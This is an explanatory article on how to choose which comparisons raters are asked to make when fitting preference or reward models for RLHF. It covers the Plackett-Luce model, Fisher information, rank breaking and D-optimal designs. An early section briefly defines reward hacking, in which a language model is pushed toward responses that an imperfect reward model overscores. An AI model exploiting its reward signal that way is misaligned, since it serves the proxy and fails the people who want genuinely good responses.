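# Choosing which comparisons to ask when learning a preference model: D-optimal designs and the Plackett-Luce model

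## Why does it matter which comparisons people are asked to make?

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of several options people will prefer. It gives each option a score, and people are more likely to choose options with higher scores. To provide the data, raters look at two or more options and pick the best or put them in order. Fitting the model means finding the scores that best explain their answers. Search companies use such models to order web pages, and developers of large language models use them to train chatbots. For chatbots, the options are alternative responses to the same prompt, and the preference model is usually called a reward model.

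Every answer costs money and takes a rater's time, and even a modest collection of options allows far more questions than anyone can afford to ask. Some answers narrow down the scores of hundreds of options at once, while others only confirm what earlier answers established.

### How language model training uses the scores

Reward models are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good responses. They then ask raters to compare the model's responses, and they fit a reward model to the raters' choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty that keeps it close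 to the version from the first stage.

In the final stage, the reward model replaces the raters. If it scores some kind of response too highly, the algorithm pushes the language model towards that kind, which researchers call reward hacking. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. They also have to choose which responses raters compare.

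### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is why developers collect judgements. A judgement could also be a mark out of five, but almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings as secondary data, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject.

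The best direct evidence for this habit predates chatbots. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to compare items in pairs. The tasks ranged from estimating the areas of circles to rating advertising taglines. To compare the two groups' errors, the researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. Direct comparison gave fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% with direct comparison and 46% with numbers, and the median times were 84 and 305 seconds. For taglines, the error rates were much closer, at 29% and 31%, but taglines have no correct answer, so "error" there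 meant disagreement between participants.

However, a comparison of two items carries at most one bit of information, while a score between 0 and 100 can carry several. Shah and colleagues showed mathematically that the estimation error shrinks at the same rate under both methods as answers accumulate, so comparing is better only when its noise per answer is low enough. None of their tasks resembled judging two long chatbot responses, and the tagline result suggests that comparing may have only a small advantage on matters of taste.

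### What an answer costs

Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference costs on the order of a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) calculate 1.30 to 1.55 dollars by dividing the crowdworker bill of a 2022 project, at least 60,000 dollars, by the number of samples, so their figure covers only labour. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the report on a family of open reward models, gives a lower range of 0.10 to 0.70 dollars per pair. Its team of fewer than 20 annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week.

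Language models can also do the labelling, for less than a cent per answer. Banerjee and colleagues found that human-labelled data never did better than machine-labelled data at equal cost. On general helpfulness, human data overtook the best machine-labelled result for two of three language models, but only when 13,000 dollars was spent on it, and on summarization it never did. A language model judged the results, which might favour machine labels, although it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. Developers still buy human answers. Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but with little bias, and machine preferences as consistent but systematically skewed, and he reports that companies regard their human data as a competitive advantage. Careful selection therefore matters more where machine labels aren't good enough, because each human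 answer costs about a hundred times as much.

### Items, features and scores

Call each option an item, and let N be the number of items. A feature vector, a list of d numbers, describes each item. Write $x_i$ for the feature vector of item i. The simplest useful preference model computes the item's score as a weighted sum of its features:

$$s_i = x_i^\top \theta = x_{i1}\theta_1 + x_{i2}\theta_2 + \dots + x_{id}\theta_d$$

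The weights θ are unknown and are the same for every item. In a reward model, the features are numbers that the language model computes internally as it processes a prompt and a response. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B, an open language model. Developers usually keep training the whole network along with the weights, so the features change too. The linear score treats the features as fixed, an approximation that makes the mathematics tractable.

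In each question, a rater ranks K items, and the budget allows T questions. When K = 2, the question is a pairwise comparison. The Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of each possible ranking based on the items' scores.

Suppose there are four responses, each with two features. The true weights on those features are (2, 1), but a fitting procedure has estimated them as (1, 1.2) from too few answers.

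| Response | Features | True score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 7 | 4.2 |
| B | (2, 2) | 6 | 4.4 |
| C | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.0 |
| D | (0, 3) | 3 | 3.6 |

The true order is A, B, C, D, and the fitted order is B, A, D, C. Four items form six pairs, and the fitted scores reverse two of them, A with B and C with D. The ranking loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order, here 2/6 or one third:

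$$R = \frac{\text{number of pairs in the wrong order}}{N(N-1)/2}$$

*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) uses this share, which runs from 0 for a perfect order to 1 for a complete reversal. Other researchers use the plain count, which would be 2 in the example. Both measures treat swapping the two best items the same as swapping the two worst. The fitted weights in the example are badly wrong, because they make the second feature the more important one, but they still order two thirds of the pairs correctly. The ranking loss depends only on whether each score difference has the correct sign.

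### How many questions there are

The number of different questions is the number of ways to pick K items out of N:

$$\binom{N}{K} = \frac{N!}{K!\,(N-K)!}$$

A set of 100 items contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 17 trillion subsets of ten. At $1.30 a question, asking about every pair once would cost about $6,400. Asking about every triple would cost about $210,000, even if ranking three items took no longer than comparing two, and a team that produces 2,500 answers a week would need more than a year. Each question would also need more than one answer, because raters make mistakes and disagree. These figures are for a single prompt with 100 responses, and each additional prompt would add its own questions.

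Asking about every pair would also be wasteful, because all six pairs in the table depend on the same two unknown weights. Suppose raters compare A with B over and over. The features of A and B differ by (1, −1), so the answers reveal only the difference θ₁ − θ₂. That does not settle the order of C and D, whose scores differ by 2θ₁ − 3θ₂. For example, weights of (2, 1) put C above D, while weights of (5, 4) reverse that order. Both predict the same answers for A against B, so no number of those answers can distinguish them.

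If some of the raters compare A with C instead, their answers reveal θ₁ + θ₂, because those items' features differ by (1, 1). The sum and the difference together determine both weights, and the weights determine the order of all six pairs, including the four that no rater saw. However many items there are, enough answers determine all d weights as long as the questions cover all d directions in which features can differ.

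### Random, fixed and adaptive selection

The simplest policy gives every subset the same chance of being chosen. Random selection needs no feature vectors or computation, and any number of raters can work at the same time, but it works poorly when informative questions are rare. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with L possible questions of two items each. All but one of the questions pair an item with features (1, 0, 0) and an item with features (0, 0, 1). The remaining question contains the only item with features (0, 1, 0), so only that question gives information about the second weight. Raters in the example score items, but the same problem arises when they compare them. With L = 1,000 and 1,000 random draws, that question comes up once on average and has a 37% chance of never coming up. Someone who looked at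 the features first would ask it hundreds of times.

With a design fixed in advance, the developer computes a probability for each possible question from the feature vectors alone, before any rater has answered, and then draws all T questions from this distribution. Labelling can still run in parallel, and the developer does not have to refit the model along the way. But the developer needs the feature vectors at the start and must solve an optimization problem over a possibly enormous set of questions. A fixed design also cannot be adjusted as answers arrive, so if early answers show that an item is clearly poor, raters still get the remaining questions about it.

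In adaptive selection, the developer refits the model after each round of answers, then asks whichever available questions would now reduce the uncertainty most. In theory, this can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies n objects represented as points in a d-dimensional space and ranked by their distance from an unknown reference point. An ordinary sorting method needs about n log₂ n comparisons, or some 660 for 100 objects. The paper's adaptive method needs slightly more than d log n on average. Random selection must compare almost all pairs to identify the exact ranking, though an approximate ranking is often good enough.

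Ailon (2012), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, allowed answers that contradict one another and sought only an order nearly as good as the best possible. In this setting too, random selection can require almost every pair, whereas his adaptive algorithm needs a number of answers that grows like n log⁵ n for n items at a given accuracy. His result concerns very large collections, since for 100 items n log⁵ n is about 200,000 with natural logarithms, far more than the 4,950 pairs that exist.

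Adaptive selection is harder to organize because raters have to wait while the developer refits the preference model. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as about six weeks of weekly deliveries, with one of the smaller contracts costing roughly $500,000. Vendors also schedule high-demand work weeks ahead. Under such terms, a developer can revise the questions perhaps five times, but not after every answer. One compromise is to compute a new fixed design for each weekly batch. Each design can then include responses from the latest version of the model being trained, which is useful because preference data seem to work best when raters judge recent responses.

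The benefit of choosing comparisons carefully depends on how many annotations are available. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compares several ways of choosing pairs. The information-based method it proposes did best when annotations were scarce, but a different method produced better rankings when they were practically unlimited.

A developer has N items with known feature vectors, raters who can rank K of them at a time, and money for T questions. The developer picks T subsets, the raters rank the items in each, and a fitting procedure uses the rankings to estimate θ. The estimate puts all N items in order, and the developer wants the subsets that make the ranking loss of that order as small as possible. Nobody can calculate this loss beforehand, because it depends on the true order, which the questions are meant to find out. The developer therefore has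 to choose the subsets using the feature vectors and a model of how people's rankings arise from the scores.

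## How does the Plackett-Luce model turn a ranking into an estimate?

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. A rater first picks the best of the items shown, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an item is proportional to the exponential of its score. R. Duncan Luce proposed this rule for single choices in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), and Robin Plackett extended it to whole rankings in 1975. According to *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017), researchers rediscovered the model several times in the last century while ranking sports teams, survey items and transport routes.

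### From scores to rankings

Write σ(k) for the item that the rater puts in position k, with $s_i$ as before for the score of item i. The probability of a whole ranking is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices:

$$P(\sigma)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp(s_{\sigma(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp(s_{\sigma(j)})}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the items still unranked at step k. The last factor is always 1, because only one item remains.

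Call exp(s) the strength of an item, and suppose a rater ranks three items A, B and C with strengths 4, 2 and 1. The rater puts A first with probability 4/7, since the strengths add up to 7. B and C remain, with strengths 2 and 1, so B then comes second with probability 2/3. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21. The same steps give the probabilities of the other five rankings.

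| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 8/21 (38.1%) |
| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 4/21 (19.0%) |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 8/35 (22.9%) |
| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 2/35 (5.7%) |
| C, A, B | 1/7 × 4/6 | 2/21 (9.5%) |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 2/6 | 1/21 (4.8%) |

A comes above B in three of these rankings, and their probabilities add up to 8/21 + 4/21 + 2/21 = 2/3. If the rater saw only A and B, the probability of preferring A would be 4/(4 + 2), which is also 2/3, so adding C doesn't change it. A is also twice as likely as B to come first, whether C is present (4/7 against 2/7) or absent (4/6 against 2/6). Researchers call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It lets a developer combine rankings of different subsets in one estimate, because the score difference between two items has the same effect in every question that contains both. However, the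 model assumes that people's preferences have this property, and sometimes they don't.

The model assumes that the rater picks items from best to worst. Imagine a rater who instead picks the worst item first, with probabilities proportional to the reciprocals of the strengths, and then the worst of the rest. This rater has the same preference probabilities for every pair of items, but puts C last with probability 4/7 (57%) rather than the 64/105 (61%) in the table. The two raters can therefore be distinguished by their rankings of three items but not by pairwise comparisons.

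### Two items, and the noise behind a choice

With K = 2 there is only one real choice, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(i \text{ above } j)=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\exp(s_i)+\exp(s_j)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s_i-s_j))}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Rankings also follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly if the rater perceives each item's score with an independent error from the standard Gumbel distribution and sorts the items by perceived score. This distribution is a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right and a standard deviation of about 1.28. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes a third version, based on waiting times, which makes it easier to see why. Each item gets a random arrival time, exponentially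 distributed with mean exp(−s), and the items are ranked in order of arrival. The probability that an item arrives first is its strength divided by the total strength. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so after the first arrival the remaining waits have the same distributions as at the start, and the same rule decides second place. Minus the logarithm of each arrival time equals the item's score plus Gumbel noise.

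Since the size of the noise is fixed, the spread of the scores measures how consistent raters are. Doubling every score keeps the order of the items but makes the answers more predictable, so a 73% preference becomes an 88% preference. Other noise distributions give other models, but Negahban and colleagues point out that the maximum-likelihood estimate is computationally intractable for many of those models.

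### Fitting the weights

Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the weights θ that give the observed rankings the highest probability. It is easier to work with the logarithm of that probability, because the logarithm turns products into sums. With linear scores $s_i = x_i^\top\theta$ and T answers, where $\sigma_t(k)$ is the item in position k of answer t, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[x_{\sigma_t(k)}^\top\theta-\log\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp\left(x_{\sigma_t(j)}^\top\theta\right)\right]$$

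This function is concave, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not also a global maximum. The first term in the bracket is linear in θ. The second term is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is convex because its curvature in any direction equals a variance and so cannot be negative. Subtracting a convex term from a linear one gives a concave function.

In the slope of the log-likelihood, each choice contributes the features of the item the rater picked minus the average features the model predicts for that choice. If raters keep picking items with more of some feature than the current weights predict, the slope for that feature is positive, and the algorithm raises its weight. Thekumparampil and colleagues use ordinary gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood. Liu and colleagues note that for pairwise comparisons, the procedure is logistic regression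 (a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes) on the differences between the two items' features.

Take again the four responses with features A = (3, 1), B = (2, 2), C = (2, 0) and D = (0, 3), and true weights (2, 1). Suppose that 100 raters compare A with B and 73 prefer A, while another 100 compare A with C and 95 prefer A. Two weights are enough to match two observed shares exactly. The two comparisons depend on θ₁ − θ₂ and θ₁ + θ₂, so

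$$\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta_2=\ln\frac{73}{27}\approx 0.99,\qquad \hat\theta_1+\hat\theta_2=\ln\frac{95}{5}\approx 2.94$$

Solving the two equations gives weights of about (1.97, 0.97). With these weights, C scores 1.01 points higher than D, so the model predicts that 73% of raters would prefer C, although nobody compared C with D. When there are more distinct questions than weights, no θ matches every share, so the algorithm searches step by step for the θ that best fits the shares overall.

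### When the answers do not settle the weights

If all 100 raters had preferred A to C, the second equation would have required the logarithm of 100/0, which is infinite. The likelihood would keep rising as θ₁ + θ₂ grew, and no finite estimate would exist. In general, the trouble arises when some vector v satisfies

$$v^\top(x_{\text{picked}}-x_{\text{passed over}})\ge 0$$

for every choice and every item that the rater passed over in it, with strict inequality at least once. Moving θ along v then makes some of the observed choices more probable and none less probable, without end. If no such v exists, a finite estimate does. It is also unique, provided that the feature differences between items shown together cover all d dimensions. When every item has its own separate score instead of a weighted sum of features, the condition for a unique estimate, up to a common shift of all scores, is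 easier to picture: however one divides the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that some rater placed above an item of the other.

The estimates are normally infinite when a reward model is fitted to few answers. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so if there are fewer than 4,096 pairwise answers and their feature differences are linearly independent, some v agrees with every answer. Developers therefore limit the size of the weights or add a penalty for large ones. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, search only among weight vectors up to a fixed length, so a maximum always exists.

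Limiting the weights does not make up for missing answers, as Zhu and colleagues show with an example of four options. All but one of the raters compare the first option with the second, and the remaining rater compares the second with the third. That answer alone determines the sign of one of the weights, and it has a 27% chance of contradicting the true order. When it does, the fitted model usually ranks the two worst options at the top, and more comparisons of the first option with the second do not help. Zhu and colleagues propose marking down options in proportion to how poorly the data cover them, but a developer who can still choose the questions could ask about the third option more often.

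Some changes to the weights leave every probability the same, because adding the same constant to all scores multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor. Raters' answers can therefore be used to estimate only the differences between scores. Researchers who give each item a separate score usually require the scores to sum to zero, but this doesn't determine the scores if the items fall into groups that raters never compare with each other. Negahban and colleagues give the example of cars and phones. If raters compare cars only with cars and phones only with phones, all the cars' scores can shift by the same amount without changing the probability of any answer.

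With linear scores, adding v to the weights leaves the ranking probabilities unchanged when $v^\top(x_i-x_j)=0$ for every two items shown together. Liu and colleagues mention the simplest case, a feature with the same value for all items. In chatbot training, raters usually compare responses to the same prompt, so their rankings cannot determine the weight of any feature that depends on the prompt alone. This doesn't matter if the developer only wants to rank responses within a prompt. It does matter when other comparisons would have supplied the missing information, as when raters compare only A with B in the four-response example.

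### How much an answer reveals

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer determines the weights. It is the negative expected curvature of the log-likelihood at the true θ. When it is large, the log-likelihood has a sharp peak, and only weights close to the peak fit the answers well.

Start with a single choice from a set R of remaining items. Let $p_i$ be the probability of picking item i, and let $\bar x_R=\sum_{i\in R}p_i x_i$ be the average of the features, weighted by these probabilities. The slope of the log-probability of picking item c is $x_c-\bar x_R$. Differentiating once more gives minus the covariance matrix of the remaining items' features:

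$$C_R=\sum_{i\in R}p_i\,(x_i-\bar x_R)(x_i-\bar x_R)^\top$$

The covariance is the same whichever item the rater picks from R. A ranking consists of several such choices, so its information is the sum of their covariances. The rater's earlier picks determine which items remain, so the formula averages over all possible rankings of the question S, with $R_k$ the set that remains at step k:

$$I_S(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}C_{R_k}\right]$$

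A covariance can also be written in terms of differences, because the spread of items around their average depends only on how far apart they are:

$$C_R=\sum_{i<j,\;i,j\in R}p_i\,p_j\,(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^\top$$

Substituting this into the previous formula gives a weighted sum over the pairs in the question:

$$I_S(\theta)=\sum_{i<j,\;i,j\in S}c_{ij}(\theta)\,(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^\top$$

The coefficient $c_{ij}$ is the expected total of $p_i p_j$ over the steps at which both items are still available. Zhu and colleagues sum over ordered pairs, which counts each pair twice, so the sum must be multiplied by one half. They include this factor in their formula for the curvature but omit it from their theorem on the estimate's variance.

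For two items, the coefficient is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater prefers the first. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the rater is equally likely to choose either, and it approaches zero as the choice becomes certain. In the four-response example, it is 0.197 for A against B and 0.045 for A against C. Because the two feature differences have the same length, an answer about A and B gives more than four times as much information along its own feature difference as an answer about A and C gives along its own.

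For the three items with strengths 4, 2 and 1, a full ranking gives coefficients of 0.195 for A and B, 0.168 for B and C, and 0.127 for A and C. Separate pairwise questions would give 0.222, 0.222 and 0.160, in the same order. The ranking therefore provides a little less information about each pair than a separate question about that pair would, but it covers all three pairs at once.

Information from independent answers adds. With many answers, the estimate's errors are approximately normal, and their covariance matrix is the inverse of the total information. After 100 answers about A and B and 100 about A and C, the standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.197), or about 0.23, for θ₁ − θ₂, and 0.47 for θ₁ + θ₂. The score difference between C and D is 2.5(θ₁ − θ₂) − 0.5(θ₁ + θ₂), so its standard error is 0.61. The true difference is 1, so the fitted model would put C and D in the wrong order about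 5% of the time. Around 85% of the variance comes from the answers about A and B, even though they give the more precise estimate, because the difference between C and D depends more on θ₁ − θ₂.

The feature differences in the information formula are known before anyone answers, but the coefficients depend on the unknown weights. Mukherjee et al. and Thekumparampil et al. build their designs from the feature differences alone.

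### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Much software for preference models accepts only pairwise comparisons. A common workaround, called rank breaking, is to split a ranking of K items into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit a Bradley-Terry model as if each pair came from a separate rater. According to Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI did this for its 2022 language model InstructGPT.

The pairs are not independent, since they all come from the same ranking. The estimate is still consistent, meaning that it converges to the true weights as full rankings accumulate. This follows from independence of irrelevant alternatives, by which A comes above B in a ranking of any length with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. Zhu and colleagues show that the true weights therefore minimize the expected pairwise loss, and their argument also covers scores that are not linear in the features.

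Discarding some of the pairs can destroy this property. Suppose that a developer keeps only neighbouring pairs, so that the ranking A, B, C yields "A above B" and "B above C", because "A above C" follows from those two. With strengths 4, 2 and 1, A and B are neighbours in four of the six possible rankings, and A is above B in 63% of those cases, compared with the true figure of 67%. For A and C, the share is 73% instead of 80%. Whether two items are neighbours depends on the rater's choices, so the pairs that remain are an unrepresentative sample. This biases the estimate, and collecting more answers does not correct it.

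Azari Soufiani and colleagues established a rule for avoiding this, which Khetan and Oh later explain. A developer who pairs an item with one ranked below it must also pair it with every other item ranked below it, and give all those pairs equal weight. The rule matters most for incomplete rankings. In one of Khetan and Oh's examples, a user's activity on six items shows that a is best, e is fifth and f is last, but leaves the order of b, c and d partly unknown. Thirteen pairs have a known order, but only six are safe to use: a above each of the other five, and e above f. Using all thirteen with equal weights causes an error that remains even with unlimited data.

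Khetan and Oh observe that with small samples an inconsistent estimate may have lower error than a consistent one, because it varies less from one dataset to the next. They simulated partial rankings of 128 items drawn from a collection of 1,024, and compared their consistent method with one that used the same number of randomly chosen pairs. As the number of rankings grew, only the consistent method's error kept shrinking.

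Splitting rankings into pairs loses precision even when the resulting estimator is consistent. Zhu and colleagues simulated between 10 and 500 rankings of four and of nine items, each item with three random features. Splitting and the full Plackett-Luce likelihood both converged, but the full likelihood gave smaller errors as the number of rankings grew, especially with nine items. Part of the loss comes from the weighting. In a ranking of nine items, the first choice produces eight pairs and the last produces one, so the first counts eight times as much. Khetan and Oh correct this by giving each pair a weight of 1/(K − p), where K is the number of items ranked and p is the position of the higher item in the pair, so that the pairs from each choice have a total weight of one.

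When all scores are equal, the variances are simple enough to work out by hand. The fraction of the information that an unweighted split retains is

$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{4(K+1)(K-H_K)},\qquad H_K=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K$$

and a similar calculation covers Khetan and Oh's weights.

| Items ranked | Information lost with equal weights | Information lost with weights 1/(K − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 2% |
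| 4 | 6% | 3% |
| 9 | 12% | 3% |

A loss of 12% means the full likelihood would reach the same precision with 12% fewer rankings. The loss from equal weights approaches 25% for very long rankings. These figures change when the scores differ, but Khetan and Oh's simulations showed a similar pattern. When users ranked their favourites from sets of 128 items, the weighted split was as accurate as the full likelihood, and the unweighted split was less accurate.

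Splitting a ranking into pairs also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Computing standard errors as if the pairs were independent understates the variance by a factor of (K + 1)/3 for rankings of K items with equal scores, or about 3.3 when K is 9.

There is little reason to split complete rankings into pairs, because the full likelihood needs only one extra sum per choice, which takes almost no computation. Splitting is more useful when rankings are incomplete. If a rater reveals only which item came tenth and which nine came above it, the full likelihood has to add up the probabilities of all 362,880 possible orders of those nine. Khetan and Oh's method replaces that sum with one pair for each item below tenth place. In their analysis, the squared error for an item in position p grows by up to a factor of about p, ignoring logarithmic terms. A developer who chooses the questions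 can avoid this increase by asking for complete rankings of small sets.

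## What does a D-optimal design choose, and why?

A design gives each possible question S a probability π(S), the share of the T questions that the developer allots to it. A D-optimal design makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible after the developer collects the answers. The D stands for determinant, which measures the size of this region. Work on optimal designs dates back to at least 1918, when the Danish statistician Kirstine Smith published designs for fitting polynomials.

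### The region of plausible weights

Mukherjee and colleagues and Thekumparampil and colleagues drop the unknown coefficients from the Fisher information, which would be exactly right if all items had the same score. Averaging the rest over the design gives the design matrix:

$$V_\pi=\sum_{S}\pi(S)\sum_{i<j;\;i,j\in S}(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^\top$$

After T answers, the covariance of the errors in the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ is roughly proportional to $V_\pi^{-1}/T$, so the weights that remain plausible form an ellipsoid around the estimate:

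$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top V_\pi\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\le \frac{r}{T}$$

The constant r sets the level of confidence. The axes of the ellipsoid point along the eigenvectors of V, and along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ the ellipsoid extends a distance of $\sqrt{r/(T\lambda)}$ from its centre. Its volume is proportional to the product of these distances. The product of the eigenvalues is the determinant, so

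$$\text{volume}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{T^{d/2}\sqrt{\det V_\pi}}$$

The design with the largest determinant therefore gives the smallest volume. In practice, developers maximise log det V, which is largest at the same design and is concave in the probabilities.

The four responses from before have features A = (3, 1), B = (2, 2), C = (2, 0) and D = (0, 3). If raters only compare A with B, the determinant is zero and the region is an endless strip, because their answers give no information about θ₁ + θ₂. If half the questions compare A with C instead, V is the identity matrix, its determinant is 1, and the region is a circle. The D-optimal design uses neither of these comparisons. Out of every 35 questions, 16 compare A with D, 15 compare B with C, and 4 compare C with D. The determinant is then 9.14, and the region has a third of the circle's area.

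All three pairs have fairly long feature differences. A and D differ by (3, −2), for instance, while A and B differ only by (1, −1). A longer difference makes the gap between two scores more sensitive to the weights, but it can also make the answer almost certain, and the developer can't tell whether it does without knowing θ.

### Two other criteria

A-optimality minimises the average variance of the individual weights, which is proportional to the trace of $V^{-1}$, but the design it chooses depends on the units of the features. Suppose a developer has one question about two responses that differ by 1 in politeness and another about two that differ by 1 in length, measured in hundreds of words. A- and D-optimality both favour asking the two questions equally often. If the developer records length in tens of words instead, the length difference becomes 10. This multiplies the determinant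 of every design by 100, so the D-optimal split stays equal. The A-optimal design now assigns 91% of the questions to politeness, although the responses and raters are the same. This matters for reward models because the internal features of a language model have no natural units.

G-optimality concerns predictions instead of weights. Leaving out the factor 1/T and a constant for the raters' noise, the prediction variance of a question is the total variance of the predicted score differences between its items:

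$$v_\pi(S)=\sum_{i<j;\;i,j\in S}(x_i-x_j)^\top V_\pi^{-1}(x_i-x_j)$$

A G-optimal design makes the largest of these variances as small as possible. This is closer to what a developer wants, since the fitted order of two items depends on the sign of their predicted score difference. Thekumparampil and colleagues justify it with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. For two items whose features differ by z,

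$$|z^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)|\le\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1}z}\;\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top M(\hat\theta-\theta)}$$

where M is proportional to the sum of the outer products over all the questions asked. The second square root measures the overall error in the weights, and with high probability it is no larger than about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the features and weights have length at most 1. The first square root depends only on the features and the choice of questions, so the developer can reduce it before any rater has answered.

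### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem

The largest variance is awkward to minimise directly, because the question with the largest variance changes as the design changes. A developer can maximise the determinant instead, because Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that D-optimality and G-optimality lead to the same designs. They considered a statistician who takes noisy measurements at chosen points to fit a weighted sum of known functions. Each measurement adds one vector's outer product to the design matrix, as a pairwise comparison does.

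A ranking of several items adds many outer products at once, so Mukherjee and colleagues extended the theorem to lists. As long as the feature differences cover all d dimensions, the following three conditions on a design π are equivalent:

- π maximises log det V.
- π minimises the largest prediction variance over all questions.
- The largest prediction variance equals d.

The four responses have two features, so the largest variance under the optimal design should be 2.

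| Pair | Feature difference | Variance if all pairs are equally likely | Share in the D-optimal design | Variance under the D-optimal design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | (1, −1) | 0.36 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, C | (1, 1) | 2.18 | 0 | 1.75 |
| A, D | (3, −2) | 2.87 | 46% | 2 |
| B, C | (0, 2) | 2.48 | 43% | 2 |
| B, D | (2, −1) | 1.40 | 0 | 1 |
| C, D | (2, −3) | 2.71 | 11% | 2 |

The D-optimal design lowers the variance of every pair, including the three that no rater compares. With equal probabilities, the developer would need 43% more questions to predict the worst pair as precisely.

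We can also see which pairs the design uses by plotting each feature difference and its negative as points, then drawing the smallest ellipse centred on the origin that contains them all. The three pairs with a variance of 2 lie on the ellipse, and the others lie inside it. With more features, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, and a D-optimal design for pairwise questions still uses only pairs on its surface.

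Kiefer and Wolfowitz recommended using the two criteria together. A statistician can guess the general form of a good design, adjust it to maximize the determinant, and then compute the largest variance. If the largest variance equals d, no other design has a larger determinant. If it is above d, the excess is an upper limit on how much log det V could still rise. With equal probabilities for the six pairs above, the excess is 0.87, and the largest possible rise is 0.58.

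### Why the two criteria agree

The proof rests on the slope of log det V. Its derivative with respect to the probability of a question is

$$\frac{\partial \log\det V_\pi}{\partial \pi(S)}=\operatorname{tr}\Big(V_\pi^{-1}\sum_{i<j;\;i,j\in S}(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^\top\Big)=v_\pi(S)$$

This is the prediction variance, so the determinant rises fastest when extra probability goes to the question whose score differences are least certain.

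The average of the prediction variances, weighted by the design's own probabilities, is the same for every design:

$$\sum_S\pi(S)\,v_\pi(S)=\operatorname{tr}(V_\pi^{-1}V_\pi)=d$$

A maximum cannot be below an average, so the largest variance is at least d whichever design the developer picks.

If π maximises log det V, then moving a little probability to any question S, by shrinking all the probabilities in proportion, cannot give log det V a positive slope. The extra probability on S adds v(S) to the slope and the shrinking subtracts the average variance, d, so v(S) − d cannot be positive. In their textbook *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári explain this condition geometrically, noting that if it failed, a small move within the permitted set would improve the result. Because the condition holds for every S, no variance exceeds d. The variances average d under π, so the largest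 is exactly d, which is the lowest value it can take under any design.

Conversely, if the largest variance is d, no small change to the design increases log det V, and because log det V is concave, no other design does better. Since the average variance is d and none exceeds it, every question with positive probability must have a variance of exactly d, as the table shows.

### How many different questions a design needs

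Mukherjee and colleagues also show that some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions, the number of independent entries in a symmetric d × d matrix. If a design uses more, the questions' contributions to V are linearly dependent, so the developer can raise some probabilities and lower others without changing V. In an optimal design, such a change also keeps the total probability at 1, because all the questions in use have the same variance. The developer can continue until one probability reaches zero, drop that question, and repeat until at most d(d + 1)/2 remain.

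For 100 items with ten features, a D-optimal design needs at most 55 of the 17 trillion ten-item subsets. But with the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, the limit is about 8.4 million, far more questions than anyone would pay for. A design can need as many subsets as the limit allows. With two features the limit is 3, and every D-optimal design for the four responses uses at least three pairs.

### When one comparison is rare

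Suppose the earlier example of a rare question now has 100 possible pairs. In 99 common pairs, an item with features (1, 0, 0) is compared with one with features (0, 0, 1), so the feature difference is (1, 0, −1). The rare pair includes the only item with features (0, 1, 0), and its feature difference is (0, 1, −1).

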